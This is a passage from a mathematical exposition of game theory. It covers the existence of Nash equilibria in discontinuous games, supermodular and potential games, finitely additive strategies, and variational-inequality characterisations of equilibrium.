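In many economic models, a small change in one choice can make a payoff jump. In an auction, for example, a bidder who offers slightly more may win instead of losing. The existence proofs for continuous payoffs do not cover these games, yet McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2009) note that many of the best-known ones, including price competition and several auctions, have pure equilibria. Since the 1980s, economists have looked for conditions under which an equilibrium exists despite the jumps.

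### Two games without an equilibrium

*Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) begins with a game that Maurice Sion described in 1958, in which a jump in payoffs is harmful. Two players choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $[0,1]$. Player 2 pays one unit to player 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 \le \tfrac12$, or if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 > \tfrac12$, and otherwise pays nothing.

The strategy sets are compact and convex, and both payoffs are quasi-concave. Against any $x_2$, only one strategy gets player 1 a payoff of 1, and a single point is a convex set. Against any $x_1$, the strategies with which player 2 pays 0 form an interval. But there is no pure equilibrium, because player 1 can always get 1 by responding to $x_2$ and player 2 can always pay 0 by responding to $x_1$. There is a mixed equilibrium in which each player picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expected payment is $\tfrac12$.

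Randomising does not help in a game that Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957. The players choose $x$ and $y$ from $[0,1]$, and player 2 pays player 1

$$K(x,y) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x + \tfrac12,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Khan and colleagues describe it as a war game. Players 1 and 2 each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, sending $x$ and $y$ respectively to the first. Player 2 already has half a unit stationed at the second. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 1's payoff is the number of battlefields won minus the number lost, plus one.

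Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of $\tfrac13$ by choosing 0, $\tfrac12$ or 1 with equal probability. No lottery guarantees more. If a lottery gives the points below $\tfrac12$ a probability of $\tfrac13$ or less, player 2 can choose $y = 1$. Player 1 then gets a positive payoff only at those points, so the expected payoff is at most $\tfrac13$. If the lottery gives them more than $\tfrac13$, player 2 can choose $y$ below $\tfrac12$ but close enough to it that $x < y$ with probability above $\tfrac13$. Player 1 then gets $-1$ in those cases and at most 1 otherwise, so the expected payoff is less than $\tfrac13$.

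Player 2 can hold the expected payoff down to $\tfrac37$ by choosing $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with probabilities $\tfrac17$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac47$, and a similar argument shows that no lottery does better. The two amounts differ by $\tfrac2{21}$, so the game has no value and no equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies. It also has no approximate equilibrium in which each player could gain less than $\tfrac1{21}$ by changing strategy. Glicksberg's theorem on mixed strategies therefore needs its assumption of continuous payoffs.

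### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

An upper semicontinuous function can jump up at a limit point but not down, and a lower semicontinuous function can jump down but not up. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin used both properties in 1986.

**Theorem (Dasgupta–Maskin).** A game with finitely many players has a pure Nash equilibrium if

- every strategy set is a non-empty, compact and convex set in a Euclidean space,
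- every payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy and upper semicontinuous in the whole profile, and
- the highest payoff that each player can reach against $x_{-i}$ is lower semicontinuous in $x_{-i}$.

Upper semicontinuity ensures that a best response exists. Together with the last condition, it also keeps the graph of best responses closed, so Kakutani's theorem applies as before. In Sion's game, the highest reachable payoffs are constant, at 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, but upper semicontinuity fails. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2$ falls towards $\tfrac12$, player 2's payoff stays at 0 and then drops to $-1$ at $x_2 = \tfrac12$.

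Reny points out that the theorem is of little use in most economic games, and a Bertrand duopoly shows why. Two firms sell the same good at a cost of 2 per unit, and each sets a price in $[0,12]$. If the lower price is $p$, customers buy $12 - p$ units from the cheaper firm, or half that amount from each firm if the prices are equal. When both charge 6, total profit is $4 \times 6 = 24$ and each firm gets 12. But if firm 1 keeps its price at 6 while firm 2's price falls toward 6, firm 1 earns 24 as long as firm 2's price is higher and only 12 once the prices are equal, a downward jump that violates upper semicontinuity.

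### Reny's theorem

In the duopoly, firm 1 loses customers at the limit, but firm 2 gains them. A firm can also avoid the loss by charging slightly less. Reny's conditions use both facts. Player $i$ can *secure* a payoff $a$ at the profile $x$ if some strategy gives player $i$ at least $a$ against $x_{-i}$ and every nearby choice by the others.

- A game is **payoff secure** if, at every profile $x$ and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, each player $i$ can secure $u_i(x) - \varepsilon$.
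- A game is **reciprocally upper semicontinuous** if, whenever profiles converge to $x$, their payoffs converge, and some player's payoff jumps down at $x$, another player's payoff jumps up there.
- A game is **better-reply secure** if, whenever $x$ is not an equilibrium and the payoffs of some profiles converging to $x$ converge to $(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$, at least one player $i$ can secure more than $\alpha_i$ at $x$.

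**Theorem (Reny).** Suppose a game has finitely many players and compact convex strategy sets, and each player's payoff is bounded and quasi-concave in their own strategy. If the game is better-reply secure, it has a pure Nash equilibrium.

The theorem comes from Reny (1999), *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*. Payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity together imply better-reply security. Suppose $x$ is not an equilibrium, and payoffs converge to $\alpha$ along a sequence of strategy profiles converging to $x$. If $\alpha$ equals the payoffs at $x$, some player can gain by deviating, and payoff security lets that player secure nearly the whole gain. If $\alpha$ differs from the payoffs at $x$, reciprocal upper semicontinuity ensures that some player $j$ earns more than $\alpha_j$ at $x$, and payoff security lets $j$ secure more than $\alpha_j$.

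The Bertrand duopoly meets both conditions. For payoff security, a firm that earns zero or less can charge 2, which earns exactly zero whatever the rival does. A firm with a positive profit must be charging no more than its rival. If it lowers its price slightly, it undercuts every price near the rival's and serves the whole market, while its profit per unit hardly changes. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity holds because the firms' joint profit depends only on the lower of the two prices and varies continuously with it, so any sudden loss to one firm is matched by an equal gain to the other. Each firm's profit is also quasi-concave in its own price, since it never falls and then rises again, so the theorem applies.

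In this game the equilibrium is easy to find without the theorem, with both firms charging 2 and earning nothing. The theorem is more useful in games such as multi-unit auctions where winners pay their own bids. These auctions have an equilibrium, but Bich and Laraki (2012) note in *A Unified Approach to Equilibrium Existence in Discontinuous Strategic Games* that nobody can construct it explicitly.

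Neither of the two simpler conditions is enough alone. Sion's game is zero-sum, so one player's loss is always the other's gain, but it is not payoff secure. At $(0, \tfrac12)$ player 1 gets 1, and no single strategy gets close to 1 against every $x_2$ near $\tfrac12$. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, constructed a payoff-secure, quasi-concave game on the unit square that also has no pure equilibrium. Player 2's best response is 0 if $x_1 \le \tfrac12$ and anything above $\tfrac12$ otherwise. Player 1's best response is 0 if $x_2 > \tfrac12$ and anything above $\tfrac12 - x_2$ otherwise. In an equilibrium, $x_2$ would therefore have to be 0 or above $\tfrac12$. If $x_2$ is 0, player 1 chooses more than $\tfrac12$, and player 2 then prefers more than $\tfrac12$. If $x_2$ is above $\tfrac12$, player 1 chooses 0, and player 2 then prefers 0.

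### An auction where both payoffs fall

Reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails in a standard first-price auction. In Reny's example, two bidders compete for one object. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Each bidder privately knows their own value for the object, drawn independently and uniformly from $[1,3]$. A strategy assigns a bid in $[0,4]$, or a lottery over such bids, to each possible value.

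Suppose both bidders bid $1 - 1/n$ if their value is at most 2, and bid 1 if it is higher. Each then expects to earn

$$\frac58 + \frac1{8n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the plans converge to always bidding 1. Before the limit, the small difference in bids gives the object to a bidder with a high value whenever the other has a low one. At the limit, every auction ends in a coin toss, which sometimes gives the object to the one with the low value, so both bidders' expected payoffs fall to $\tfrac12$.

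Even so, either bidder can secure more than the limiting payoff of $\tfrac58$. Suppose bidder 1 always bids $\tfrac98$. If bidder 2's plan is close enough to always bidding 1, bidder 2 bids less than $\tfrac98$ with probability at least $\tfrac67$. Bidder 1's average value is 2, so the expected payoff is at least $\tfrac67\,(2 - \tfrac98) = \tfrac34$. This calculation covers only one sequence of plans, but Reny proved in 1999 that a large class of first-price auctions is better-reply secure.

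### How the proofs work

When payoffs are continuous, the proof shows that the best-response mapping has a fixed point. When payoffs jump, a player may have no best response, or the graph of best responses may not be closed. Most proofs in this literature therefore use better replies. They assume that the game has no equilibrium, so that at every profile some player can gain by deviating, and use these deviations to build a mapping that leads to a contradiction.

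The argument is shortest for a symmetric game. Let two players choose from the same compact, convex set $Z$ in a Euclidean space, and let $u(w,z)$ be the payoff from choosing $w$ when the other player chooses $z$. Assume that $u$ is quasi-concave in $w$ and that, whenever $(z,z)$ is not an equilibrium, there is a single $\hat z$ in $Z$ with $u(\hat z,z') > u(z',z')$ for every $z'$ near $z$. Baye, Tian and Zhou proved in 1993 that such a game has a symmetric equilibrium. The following argument is a simplified version of one by Bich and Laraki.

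1. Suppose there is no symmetric equilibrium. Then every $z$ has a neighbourhood throughout which one fixed reply $\hat z$ is better. Because $Z$ is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Call their replies $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_m$.
2. Give each reply a weight $\beta_k(z) \ge 0$ that varies continuously with $z$ and is zero outside the $k$-th neighbourhood, with the weights adding up to one at every $z$. The weighted average $b(z) = \sum_k \beta_k(z)\,\hat z_k$ is then a continuous function from $Z$ to itself.
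3. By Brouwer's theorem, $b(z^*) = z^*$ for some $z^*$. Every reply with a positive weight at $z^*$ earns more than $z^*$ does against $z^*$, and by quasi-concavity so does their average. But their average is $z^*$, which cannot earn more than itself.

Games without symmetry are harder because the player who can gain may change between profiles. Near prices $(6,6)$ in the Bertrand duopoly, at least one firm can always gain by cutting its price to $6 - \varepsilon$, but not always the same one. If firm 1 charges slightly less than 6 and firm 2 charges 6, only firm 2 gains from the cut. Since 1999, researchers have weakened Reny's condition by letting players secure a payoff with several strategies, or with strategies that vary with the profile. Reny's review lists eleven sufficient conditions, the weakest of which follows from each of the others.

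The same theorems apply to mixed strategies if lotteries over pure strategies are treated as strategies. The conditions must then hold for the lotteries, and checking them for pure strategies is not enough. For example, Carmona showed that the Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies but not in mixed strategies.

Dasgupta and Maskin gave conditions on the original payoffs that avoid this difficulty. They assumed that the sum of the payoffs is upper semicontinuous and that payoffs jump only along finitely many diagonals, such as where prices are equal. They also assumed, roughly, that a player loses almost nothing by randomizing over a small interval around a choice. The Sion–Wolfe game meets the first two conditions but not the third, because against an opponent at 1, a player gets 0 by choosing exactly 1 but $-1$ by choosing slightly less.

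### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

Many jumps occur only at ties, where the model's rule for dividing the customers or the prize can be arbitrary. Suppose firm 1 in the Bertrand duopoly has a unit cost of 2 and firm 2 a unit cost of 4. If tied firms split the market equally, there is no pure equilibrium. Firm 1 wants to charge just under 4, but whatever price it picks below 4, a slightly higher one earns more.

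If customers instead go to the lower-cost firm when prices are equal, $(4,4)$ is an equilibrium. Firm 1 serves the whole market and earns $2 \times 8 = 16$. It would lose every customer by charging more and would earn less by charging less, while firm 2 could win customers only by selling at a loss. When prices must be in whole units of money, firm 1 charges one unit less than 4. Bich and Laraki observe that the outcome approaches $(4,4)$ as the unit shrinks.

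Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, generalised the idea by allowing, at each profile, any payoffs that are limits of payoffs at nearby profiles, or averages of such limits. Where the original payoffs are continuous, this leaves them unchanged. A solution is a rule that selects one of the permitted payoff lists at every profile, together with a mixed equilibrium of the resulting game. They proved that a solution exists whenever payoffs are bounded and measurable and the strategy sets are compact metric spaces, such as closed and bounded sets of real numbers. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, added that players need not randomise if the strategy sets are also convex and the payoffs quasi-concave. Carmona and Podczeck (2018), in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous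 games*, concluded that Reny's conditions do not imply those of Simon and Zame, or vice versa.

The drawback of this generality is that the solution may belong to a different game. Khan and colleagues object that in an auction the tie-breaking rule is part of the game, so changing it can make the result irrelevant to the auction in question. They also object that a solution can include a strategy that nobody would choose under the original payoffs. In one of their examples, a player earns $a$ for choosing any $a$ in $(0,1]$ but earns 2 for choosing 0. A sharing rule may replace that 2 with 0, the limit of the payoffs as $a$ approaches 0. The player then chooses 1, although choosing 0 is strictly better in the original game.

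### Supermodular games

All the pure-strategy theorems so far assume quasi-concave payoffs. One way to avoid this assumption is to restrict where the best responses lie. In 1981, Kazuo Nishimura and James Friedman assumed that payoffs are continuous and that, at every profile that is not an equilibrium, some player's best responses all lie on the same side of that player's current strategy in at least one coordinate. The game between the hider and the seeker violates this condition at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The hider's best responses there are 0 and 1, on opposite sides of $\tfrac12$, and the seeker is already playing a best response.

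A second approach replaces convexity with order. Suppose each strategy is a number in a closed interval and payoffs are continuous. The game is supermodular if raising one's own strategy becomes no less worthwhile when others raise theirs. For smooth payoffs, this means that

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } j \ne i.$$

If strategies are lists of numbers, the components of a player's own strategy must complement one another in the same way. Price competition between firms with similar but not identical products is a standard example, because when one firm raises its price, raising prices becomes more attractive to the other.

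In such a game, a player's largest best response never falls when the others raise their strategies. Suppose it did fall, from $a$ to some smaller $b$. Since $a$ was at least as good as $b$ before the others raised their strategies, it must still be at least as good afterwards, so $b$ is not the largest best response. In 1979, Donald Topkis combined this fact with Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed-point theorem.

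**Theorem (Tarski, for intervals).** Let $f$ map profiles to profiles, and suppose that raising entries of $x$ never lowers any entry of $f(x)$. Then $f$ has a fixed point. One fixed point is the largest in every entry, and one is the smallest in every entry.

The proof uses neither continuity nor convexity. Let $s$ be the entry-by-entry least upper bound of all profiles $x$ with $x \le f(x)$ in every entry. Each such $x$ satisfies $x \le f(x) \le f(s)$, so $s \le f(s)$. Applying $f$ to both sides gives $f(s) \le f(f(s))$, so $f(s)$ is itself one of these profiles and $f(s) \le s$. Hence $f(s) = s$. Every other fixed point is also one of these profiles, so $s$ is the largest. Reversing the inequalities and taking the greatest lower bound gives the smallest.

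If $f$ maps each profile to the players' largest best responses, then $s$ is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is larger in any entry. In one dimension, a graph shows why. An increasing function can jump only upwards, so it cannot jump from above the diagonal to below it.

Example B does not look supermodular, because more power from one transmitter makes power less valuable to the other. The cross-derivative is $-4$. But we can measure the second transmitter's strategy by its silence, $z = 1 - x_2$, instead of its power. The payoffs become

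$$u_1 = x_1(4z - 1) - x_1^2, \qquad u_2 = (1-z)(3 - 4x_1) - (1-z)^2,$$

and both cross-derivatives are now $+4$. The best responses are $2z - \tfrac12$ for $x_1$ and $2x_1 - \tfrac12$ for $z$, each clipped at 0 and 1, so both rise. In terms of $(x_1, z)$, the largest equilibrium is $(1,1)$ and the smallest is $(0,0)$. These are the corner equilibria $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the original powers, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ lies between them.

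The cost term does not affect the cross-derivatives, so a pure equilibrium would still exist if any other continuous cost of power replaced $x_i^2$, even one that made the payoffs not quasi-concave. One would also exist if the transmitters had only ten power settings. Vives (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, explains that strategy sets need only be complete lattices, ordered sets where every collection of strategies has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The method therefore also covers indivisible choices and strategies that are themselves functions.

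Reversing a scale does not always work. With three transmitters that all interfere with each other, at least two must use the same scale, and the cross-derivatives between those two remain negative. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, reversal works for two firms that choose quantities and face linear demand, but not in more general markets. In the game between the hider and the seeker, the cross-derivatives are $-2$ and $+2$, and reversing either player's scale only swaps the signs, so one is still negative.

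The largest and smallest equilibria also limit what the players might do if they are not in equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that these equilibria are the upper and lower bounds on the rationalisable strategies, which are those that remain after repeatedly discarding any that are never a best response to what is left. In Example B, the bounds are 0 and 1 for both transmitters, so they don't rule out any strategy.

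### Equilibria in finitely additive strategies

Khan and colleagues keep the payoffs unchanged and use the same finitely additive lotteries as in Wald's integer game, whose probabilities need only add up across finitely many events. Their existence theorem requires only that payoffs be bounded, so it also covers games with jumps. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the argument that player 1 cannot guarantee more than $\tfrac13$ relied on the step that if $x$ is below $\tfrac12$ with probability above $\tfrac13$, then $x$ is also below some particular $y < \tfrac12$ with probability above $\tfrac13$. This step needs ordinary probability. A finitely additive lottery can place probability "just under $\tfrac12$", so that all of it lies in every interval $(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon, \tfrac12)$ and none of it lies below any particular $y < \tfrac12$.

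For finitely many players, the existence proof resembles the grid proof of Glicksberg's theorem. For each finite selection of strategies and each margin of error, Khan and colleagues form the set of all approximate equilibria of finite games that include that selection, together with their limits. Nash's theorem ensures that these sets are not empty, and any finite number of them overlap. Because the space of finitely additive probabilities is compact, all the sets have at least one point in common. At such a point no pure deviation is profitable, since every pure strategy belongs to some finite selection. The proof allows payoffs to jump because finitely additive probabilities converge in this space only if the expected value of every bounded function converges, including the discontinuous ones.

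The main obstacle in earlier attempts was that Fubini's theorem can fail. For ordinary lotteries, the theorem guarantees that averaging a bounded measurable payoff over one player's lottery and then over the other's gives the same result in either order. This fails in Wald's game when both players use lotteries that give every integer probability zero. Whatever integer player 1 chooses, player 2's is larger with probability one, so averaging over player 2's lottery first gives player 1 an expected payoff of $-1$. Averaging over player 1's lottery first gives $+1$.

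Samuel Karlin overlooked this problem in 1950 when he claimed that every zero-sum game on the unit square with a bounded measurable payoff has a finitely additive equilibrium. Khan and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game in which both players respond optimally by Karlin's method and each appears to earn $-1$, although their payoffs must sum to zero.

To avoid this, they make the joint probability over profiles part of the equilibrium and use it to evaluate every deviation. It must agree with independent choices on any event that restricts each player's strategy separately, such as "player 1's integer is even and player 2's is odd". The players' separate lotteries need not determine the probability of an event that compares their strategies, such as "player 1's integer is larger". Limits of equilibria in finite games always have a suitable joint probability, because the players in each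 finite game randomise independently.

Allowing finitely additive lotteries changes little if strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, since every finitely additive equilibrium then has an ordinary equilibrium with the same payoffs. In other games, the players' lotteries no longer determine their expected payoffs. In Wald's game, every number from $-1$ to $1$ is player 1's payoff in some equilibrium, and three payoffs, $-1$, 0 and 1, remain even if we consider only limits of finite games. It is also impossible to write down a lottery over all sets of integers that gives each integer a probability of zero, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice.

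A zero-sum game can also have several values, depending on the finite grids used to approximate it. Khan and colleagues replaced the intervals in the Sion–Wolfe game with ever finer finite grids. If both players have the same grid, player 1's payoff is $\tfrac25$. If the grids differ, the payoff is $\tfrac13$ when player 2 has the point closest to $\tfrac12$ from below, and $\tfrac37$ when player 1 has it. Khan and colleagues accept this result because they think a game on a continuum is not fully specified until the modeller decides which large finite sets the continuum represents.

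## Conditions that identify an equilibrium

An existence proof shows that a concave game has an equilibrium, but not how to recognise one. Checking a profile against the definition requires comparing each player's strategy with every alternative. If the payoffs are concave and differentiable, we only need to check their slopes at that profile.

### First-order conditions and the pseudogradient

Suppose that player $i$ picks a number from an interval $[a,b]$ and that $x^*$ is an equilibrium. If $x_i^*$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the slope $\partial u_i/\partial x_i$ must be zero there, because otherwise a small step in one direction would raise the payoff. If $x_i^*=a$, the player can only move up, so the slope must be zero or negative. If $x_i^*=b$, the player can only move down, so the slope must be zero or positive.

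When a strategy is a list of numbers, the slope becomes the gradient $\nabla_i u_i$, which lists the slopes of $u_i$ in each of player $i$'s own numbers. A single condition then covers both the interior and the edges. Let $x_i$ be any other strategy in $X_i$. Since $X_i$ is convex, the player can move a fraction $t$ of the way from $x_i^*$ to $x_i$. This cannot raise the payoff if $x_i^*$ is a best response, so

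$$\frac{u_i\bigl(x_i^* + t(x_i - x_i^*),\, x_{-i}^*\bigr) - u_i(x^*)}{t} \le 0 \quad \text{for } 0 < t \le 1.$$

As $t$ shrinks to zero, the left-hand side converges to an inner product, and therefore

$$\langle \nabla_i u_i(x^*),\, x_i - x_i^* \rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x_i \in X_i.$$

The inner product $\langle a, b\rangle$ multiplies the vectors $a$ and $b$ entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors form an acute angle.

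The pseudogradient stacks the players' gradients into one vector:

$$v(x) = \bigl(\nabla_1 u_1(x), \dots, \nabla_n u_n(x)\bigr).$$

With two players, $v$ is $(12 - 2x_1 - x_2,\ 12 - x_1 - 2x_2)$ in Example A and $(3 - 2x_1 - 4x_2,\ 3 - 4x_1 - 2x_2)$ in Example B. Each entry comes from a different player's payoff, so $v$ need not be the gradient of a single function.

### The variational inequality

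**Theorem.** In a concave game whose payoffs are differentiable in each player's own strategy, a profile $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if and only if

$$\langle v(x^*),\, x - x^* \rangle \le 0 \quad \text{for every profile } x.$$

This condition is a variational inequality. If $x^*$ is an equilibrium, each player's first-order condition holds, and adding them up gives the inequality. For the converse, let $x$ differ from $x^*$ only in player $i$'s strategy, so that the other players' terms vanish and $\langle \nabla_i u_i(x^*), x_i - x_i^*\rangle \le 0$. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

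$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \le u_i(x^*) + \langle \nabla_i u_i(x^*),\, x_i - x_i^* \rangle \le u_i(x^*),$$

and player $i$ cannot gain by deviating.

Only the second half of the proof uses concavity, and quasi-concavity would not be enough. A single player who earns $x^3$ for choosing $x$ in $[-1,1]$ has a quasi-concave payoff with slope zero at $x = 0$, but the best choice is 1.

In Example A, the pseudogradient at $(4,4)$ is $(0,0)$, so the inequality holds for every $x$. At $(3,3)$ it is $(3,3)$, and its inner product with the step to $(4,4)$ is 6, so $(3,3)$ is not an equilibrium. In Example B, the pseudogradient at the corner $(1,0)$ is $(1,-1)$. The first transmitter would like more power than the limit allows, and the second would like less than zero. The inequality becomes

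$$(x_1 - 1) - x_2 \le 0,$$

which holds throughout the square. At the corner $(1,1)$ the pseudogradient is $(-3,-3)$, which points back into the square, so the test fails.

*The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes the test geometrically, with the pseudogradient as an arrow starting at $x^*$. The profile is an equilibrium if the arrow forms an angle of at least 90° with every line from $x^*$ to another profile. If $x^*$ is in the interior, the arrow must have length zero. On a flat edge, the arrow may also point straight out, and at a corner it may point in any direction within a wedge.

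Li and colleagues also apply the condition to finite games with mixed strategies. The gradient of a player's expected payoff with respect to their own probabilities is then the list of expected payoffs from their pure strategies. The inequality holds exactly when each player gives positive probability only to those of their pure strategies with the highest expected payoff.

A variational inequality also provides a second route to existence. Let $\Pi(z)$ be the profile closest to a point $z$, which may lie outside the set of profiles. In geometry, $p$ is the closest point to $z$ exactly when $\langle z - p,\, x - p\rangle \le 0$ for every profile $x$. Setting $z = x^* + v(x^*)$ and $p = x^*$ turns this into the variational inequality, which is therefore equivalent to

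$$x^* = \Pi\bigl(x^* + v(x^*)\bigr).$$

At the corner $(1,0)$ of Example B, for instance, following the arrow leads to $(2,-1)$, and the closest point of the square is $(1,0)$ again. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) point out in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* that the right-hand side is a continuous function of the profile if $v$ is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point on any compact convex set. The general result is named after Hartman and Stampacchia (1966), who published it in *On some non-linear elliptic differential-functional equations*. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2016), in *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games*, combine it with the equivalence above to prove that an equilibrium exists. Their players minimise costs, which reverses the inequalities.

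This approach requires stronger assumptions than the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, because payoffs must be concave and have continuous gradients. But it doesn't use best responses, so it doesn't need Kakutani's theorem.

A stricter condition uses the pseudogradient at every other profile instead of at $x^*$. A Minty solution is a profile $x^*$ with $\langle v(x),\, x - x^*\rangle \le 0$ for every $x$, which means the pseudogradient never points away from $x^*$. Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Beyond Monotone Variational Inequalities*, recall that if $v$ is continuous, every Minty solution solves the variational inequality, and that the converse holds in monotone games. The equilibrium $(4,4)$ of Example A is a Minty solution. Example B has no Minty solution. At $(0,1)$, for instance, the pseudogradient is $(-1,1)$, which points directly away from the equilibrium $(1,0)$. Many proofs that an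 algorithm converges assume that a Minty solution exists.

### The Nikaido–Isoda function

The variational inequality separates equilibria from other profiles, but it doesn't measure how far a profile is from being one. For that we can use the sum of the players' gains from switching alone, $\Phi(x,y)$, with which Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*, proved existence. Let $V(x)$ be the maximum of $\Phi(x,y)$ over all profiles $y$. Each $y_i$ appears in only one term of the sum, so we can maximise the terms separately:

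$$V(x) = \sum_i \Bigl[\max_{y_i \in X_i} u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\Bigr].$$

Each term of $V(x)$ is nonnegative because player $i$ can always stay at $x_i$, so $V(x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is an equilibrium. This holds without concavity or differentiability, provided the maxima exist.

At $(3,3)$ in Example A, each player could raise their payoff from 18 to 20.25, so $V(3,3) = 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5$. More generally, a player's possible gain is the square of the distance between their effort and their best response, which gives

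$$V(x) = \Bigl(x_1 - \frac{12 - x_2}{2}\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(x_2 - \frac{12 - x_1}{2}\Bigr)^2.$$

If $r$ is the straight-line distance from $x$ to $(4,4)$, expanding the squares shows that $V(x)$ lies between $\tfrac14 r^2$ and $\tfrac94 r^2$. A small value of $V$ therefore means the profile is close to the equilibrium. But $V$ is not proportional to distance. The profiles $(3,3)$ and $(5,3)$ are equally far from $(4,4)$, but $V$ is 4.5 at $(3,3)$ and 0.5 at $(5,3)$. At $(5,3)$ one player fishes too much and the other too little, so each is half an hour from a best response.

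In any game, if $V(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from $x$. Showing that an equilibrium is nearby requires a separate argument, like the one for Example A.

Computing $V$ means solving one maximisation problem per player. Huang and Zhang use a simpler measure, the gap function, which with payoffs instead of costs is

$$G(x) = \max_y\, \langle v(x),\, y - x\rangle.$$

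$G(x)$ is zero exactly at solutions of the variational inequality, and computing it means maximising an expression that is linear in $y$. In a concave game $G(x)$ is never less than $V(x)$, because the tangent never underestimates a gain and can overestimate it by a large amount. At $(3,3)$ in Example A, each player's payoff has slope 3 and each player has 9 more hours available, so $G = 27 + 27 = 54$, compared with $V = 4.5$.

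The two measures are related because the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to $y$ is the pseudogradient when $y = x$. In a paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Urias'ev studied maps obtained this way from functions of two arguments, partly as a basis for step-by-step methods of finding equilibria.

### Potential games

In some games, a single function records every player's incentives. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced these potential games in 1996. A potential is a function $P$ of the whole profile such that

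$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) = P(y_i, x_{-i}) - P(x)$$

for every player $i$, every profile $x$ and every alternative $y_i$. If the payoffs are differentiable, $P$ has the same slope in $x_i$ as $u_i$ does, so the pseudogradient is the gradient of $P$.

There is a simple test when each strategy is a number in an interval and payoffs have continuous second derivatives. A potential exists if and only if

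$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} \quad \text{for all players } i \ne j \text{ at every profile.}$$

If a potential $P$ exists, both sides equal its cross-derivative, so they equal each other. Conversely, any vector field on a box whose cross-derivatives match in this way is the gradient of some function.

Both examples pass. The cross-derivatives are $-1$ for every pair of players in Example A and $-4$ for both transmitters in Example B. To find the potential, start with everyone at zero, move the players to $x$ one at a time and add up each mover's change in payoff. In Example A with two players, the first gains $x_1(12 - x_1)$ and the second then gains $x_2(12 - x_1 - x_2)$, so

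$$P_A(x) = 12(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_1x_2.$$

With $n$ players, the last term becomes the sum of $x_ix_j$ over all pairs. The same steps in Example B give

$$P_B(x) = 3(x_1 + x_2) - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 4x_1x_2.$$

The potential differs from the players' total payoff. In Example A, the total contains $-2x_1x_2$ because each player's fishing reduces the other's catch, but the potential contains only $-x_1x_2$. Moving from $(4,4)$ to $(3,3)$ therefore lowers the potential from 48 to 45 but raises the total payoff from 32 to 36.

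A profile that maximises the potential is an equilibrium, since any player who could gain by deviating would raise the potential above its maximum. So every game with compact strategy sets and a continuous potential has a pure equilibrium, even if its strategy sets are not convex and its payoffs are not quasi-concave.

The converse can fail, because an equilibrium only has to maximise the potential along each player's own axis. In Example B the potential is 2 at the corner equilibria $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, its highest value on the square, but $\tfrac32$ at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If both transmitters use the same power $s$, the potential is $6s - 6s^2$, which is largest at $s = \tfrac12$. If one raises its power by $t$ while the other lowers its power by $t$, the potential is

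$$P_B\bigl(\tfrac12 + t,\ \tfrac12 - t\bigr) = \tfrac32 + 2t^2,$$

which is smallest at $t = 0$. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass. The transmitters could raise the potential only by changing their powers together.

If the potential is concave in the whole profile, as in Example A, every equilibrium maximises it, because the variational inequality is then the usual condition for the maximum of a concave function.

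Most games fail the test, including the game between the hider and the seeker, whose cross-derivatives have opposite signs. Example A would fail too if the return per hour were a curved function $p(X)$ of total effort instead of $12 - X$, because the cross-derivatives would be $p' + x_ip''$ and $p' + x_jp''$. But as long as payoffs are positive, replacing each one with its logarithm does not change the best responses, and the new payoffs $\log x_i + \log p(X)$ have the potential

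$$\log x_1 + \dots + \log x_n + \log p(X).$$

### When payoffs are not concave

Without concavity, every equilibrium still solves the variational inequality, but a solution need not be an equilibrium. *Existence of Solutions for Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (Arefizadeh and Nedić, 2026) calls any solution a quasi-Nash equilibrium, following Jong-Shi Pang and Gesualdo Scutari. Kosohorská and colleagues call it a first-order Nash equilibrium. A local Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by a sufficiently small change of strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is a local one, and if payoffs are differentiable, every local equilibrium is a quasi-Nash equilibrium.

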